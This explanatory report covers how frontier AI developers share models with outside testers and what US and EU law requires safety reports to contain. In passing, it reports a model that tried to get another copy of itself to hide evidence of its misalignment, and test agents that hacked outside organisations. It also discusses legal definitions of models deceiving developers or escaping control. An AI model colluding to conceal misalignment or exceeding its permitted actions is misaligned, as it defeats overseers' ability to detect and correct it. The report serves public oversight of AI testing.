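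METR accepts such terms because early access lets it learn things it couldn't otherwise. OpenAI showed METR Sol's raw reasoning and told it about internal incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can review sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, so the developer can be believed without revealing its secrets. But readers have to trust a tester who may want to be invited back. A clear statement of the terms, like METR's, at least lets them judge how much weight to give the result.

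### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on what a developer's employees feel free to tell testers. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

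OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't give specifics or link the firings to METR.

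Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on October 8 in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules in place at the time. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could access for recruiting. The letter says she had asked for that access to end, then opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a news story about Astra's reasoning.

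The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't described the violations in detail, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. But the uncertainty is bad for outside testing, because employees who don't know which conversations with METR could get them fired will probably tell METR less.

### Embedded assessors

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to restrict auditors. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, named the company's first four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behavior) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). OpenAI therefore kept working with METR, but it offered narrower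 access than Altman had promised.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. A critic told NPR that none of the four outside groups can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

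OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the program but argues that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

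METR's part comes closest to filling the gap it described in June. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about those models. Its full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee.

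That restriction could keep the most important findings from the public. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so an assessor working under Transluce's terms couldn't have published a warning about it.

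## What must a report contain by law, and how complete are the reports?

Outside testers see only what a developer agrees to show them, but the law now requires developers to publish some information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

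### Who must report, and what

The California column below follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The EU column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
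| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new or substantially modified model | The same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| For the regulator only | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents | The same | Full framework and model report; serious incidents |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
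| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In California, anyone who releases a frontier model must publish basic facts about it by the day of release, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and what else it did to follow its safety framework. The developer can put all of this in a system card.

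A card can therefore have legal consequences. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A large developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. For example, the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, as long as the company explained the change.

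New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The main addition is an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must register with the office and pay for its work.

The EU relies more on its regulator. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market, according to the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. They also send the EU's AI Office a detailed model report before then,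 according to the law firm BCLP. The Code asks for a public summary only if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so the public may never see the most detailed document about a model.

### What the laws leave open

None of these laws specifies which tests a developer must run or what score is acceptable. A large developer could arguably satisfy California's rule on summaries with a few sentences stating that it gave the model four sets of biology questions, the model stayed below the company's threshold, no outside evaluators took part, and the usual safeguards are in place. The developer chooses the threshold, and the statute doesn't require it to report the score, the number of questions or how hard it tried to draw out the model's full ability. The EU's Code has stricter procedural requirements, but developers still write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

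The vagueness is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. In return, the companies disclose evidence that government can check and use to write better rules later. Several of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the California agency that receives the companies' reports. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

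The argument is strong for the choice of tests. If a 2025 statute had required ExploitBench, developers would now have to run a hacking test on which GPT-6 Astra scores 100%. The argument is weaker for how developers report results, because readers will always need to know how many questions a test had, how human experts scored and whether the safeguards were on. A law could require those facts without naming any test.

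The American laws also cover only part of what a typical card contains. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This is a much lower bar than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. But the incident must also be of a listed kind:

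- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A model that helps a human hacker who directs every step doesn't clearly fit any of these. Yet most of the cybersecurity safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards are meant to prevent that kind of help. Tests of self-harm conversations, political bias and health advice also fall outside the definition, which means that much of a long card is voluntary.

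Some smaller and updated models also don't need a report. A model trained separately with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under either state's law, however capable it is. If the developer makes a small model by further training a large one, the original training counts toward the limit. But neither law mentions distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers, so it is unclear whether any of the large model's computing power counts. For updates, the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial enough to require a new report. A developer that defines minor changes broadly could therefore release many versions under one card.

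Finally, the public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others. OpenAI therefore wouldn't have had to publish one for the unreleased research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. But its confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services would have to cover the risk from using such a model internally.

The break-in may not have been a "critical safety incident" under California's definition. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to produce that behavior. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so this exception probably wouldn't apply. But a regulator would still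 have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, not merely that they broke its rules.

### European enforcement

The EU's rules took effect on August 2, 2025, became enforceable for new models a year later, and will become enforceable for older models in August 2027, according to the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines.

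So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents had hacked outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

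In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not yet fined a developer under these rules.

The AI Act exempts research, so the cases may depend on whether it applies to testing at all. Some lawyers think the exemption covers both companies' incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have strong powers over models on the market but little control over the work in which the most serious known incidents happened.

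A fine of 3% of yearly sales would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. It is uncertain whether the AI Office has enough staff to enforce the rules. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the chapter, and warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold.

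### How the developers compare

The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Two areas are directly relevant to safety reports. "Risk assessment" covers tests of dangerous capabilities, elicitation, human trials and outside testing, and "information sharing" covers openness more generally.

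| Developer | Safety framework published | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ | B− |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | F | D |
| Z.ai | No | F | D |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− |

The top three companies scored far above the other six. The divide isn't simply between American and Chinese companies, since the French company Mistral had the lowest overall score.

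The grades have some weaknesses. Reviewers chose their own weights. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. The evidence predates the cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The risk assessment grades are still useful as a rough ranking, and the panel's comments help explain them.

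OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report tests on weapons, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind also covers manipulation, which it treats as a severe risk. The index found no data on AI research ability from xAI and described xAI's evaluations as having gaping holes.

Developers document their test methods in different ways. OpenAI gives the number of questions and the human comparison for its main biology tests. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model includes confidence intervals and long appendices. Google DeepMind splits the material for Gemini 3 Pro among a short model card, a separate report on severe risks and a supplement on methods, so someone who reads only the card will miss most of the argument.

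**Thresholds.** OpenAI states a numerical threshold for many individual tests, though its final ratings depend on judgment. Anthropic mostly describes its thresholds in words, and the index recommends replacing these descriptions with numbers. The index found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a release decision. Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no published framework, so readers have no stated standard for judging their results.

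The index ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment partly because of its varied external testing. The Astra card includes work by the UK AI Security Institute, Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo Research and Gray Swan. California's law requires large developers to describe how far outsiders were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

**Timing.** OpenAI published the Astra card on the day it released the model. Developers used to do this less reliably. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, and xAI published one for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model that summer. California now requires covered developers to publish their reports by the day of release.

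Chinese developers also publish model cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which compares 28 cards from nine companies, includes those for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (July 2026) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (August). The developers' duties under California's law depend on revenue and computing power. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold because its affiliates' revenue counts. A smaller laboratory might not, and would then have to report only the basic facts even if its model exceeded the computing threshold. That gap would be serious if the laboratory also released the model's weights, because it couldn't recall them.

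### Do longer reports explain more?

Completeness depends on what a reader needs. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies out of 100, also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024. New indicators and newly added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. IBM's score reflects its openness, but doesn't mean that IBM is best at testing for dangerous capabilities. Its models are also less likely to have such capabilities.

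Another approach is to check whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta and tried to trace each safety claim through five steps: the measured ability, the threshold, the safeguard, the remaining risk and the decision to release.

Two documents explained their reasoning well. In its Claude 4 card, Anthropic said it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could neither show that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold nor rule this out. Meta first described the risk from Muse Spark without safeguards, which was probably high in chemistry and biology, and then the risk that remained with them. This shows readers that Meta's case depends on the safeguards, so they know to look for evidence that the safeguards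 work.

Samadi found that companies often state a conclusion without giving the decision rule they used to reach it. A scorecard makes this worse, because people may remember that GPT-4o was rated "medium" risk but forget which tests led to that rating. The study is one person's reading of eight documents, three of them from before 2025. But OpenAI's September 2026 appendix on GPT-6 Luna has a similar gap, since its table omits the GPT-5.6 Sol scores that the biology argument depends on.

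A longer report isn't necessarily more useful. The Astra card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems, and a reader looking for the reasoning behind one rating has to find it among dozens of unrelated results.

### A standard for reporting tests

STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, is an attempt to fix this for individual tests. It is a checklist of what a developer should report about an evaluation, drawn up with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The first version covers chemical and biological tests and comes with a three-page template. Its criteria fall into six groups:

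1. **Relevance:** which threat the test bears on, and what ability it measures.
2. **Construction and grading:** how many items the test has, who wrote them and how the developer scored the answers.
3. **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which tools and safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the best performance.
4. **Model performance:** the scores, with their uncertainty.
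5. **Baseline:** how people or other models did on the same test.
6. **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and how the result supports that conclusion.

OpenAI's virology test for Astra does fairly well by these criteria. The card gives the number of questions, a comparison with experts, a threshold, and scores with and without refusals counted as correct. The GPT-5.1 addendum from November 2025 would fail almost every item, because it covers severe risks in one paragraph and gives no scores. Luna's biology results fall in between, with scores and thresholds but no upper bound to account for refusals.

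A completed checklist doesn't guarantee a good test, since a developer could fill in every box for a test too easy to detect danger. But a checklist would make such weaknesses easier to see. If several developers used the same format, readers could also tell when two companies' scores on the same benchmark came from different tools or different numbers of attempts.

### Reasons to withhold detail

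Some omissions protect the public. If a card identified a step in making a pathogen that the model had explained well, an attacker would know what to ask. Anyone who reads a working jailbreak can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Publishing test items can also ruin a test for the next model. OpenAI's biology tests based on unpublished experiments would lose much of their value if the company published those experiments' results.

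The state laws let a developer redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

But developers often leave out much more than these reasons justify. A company can keep its test questions secret and still report that there were 65 of them, that the model answered 40 correctly and that experts averaged 30. Those numbers wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Trade secrecy is the easiest of the permitted reasons to abuse, because almost any detail about a model has some commercial value.

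When details really are too dangerous to publish, a regulator or auditor can review them on the public's behalf. This works better in Europe than in California, because the EU's AI Office receives a full model report under confidentiality rules and can ask for more information. California's regulator gets summaries of the risks from internal use, and the statute doesn't require developers to hand over unredacted versions of their public reports. The state's attorney general could presumably obtain them in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

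Confidential review also gives the public little information. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report of anonymized, combined information about critical incidents. That may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not whether a particular company's card left out something important. For each model, a regulator could state whether it had seen the full evidence and whether the published summary described it fairly, without revealing anything dangerous.
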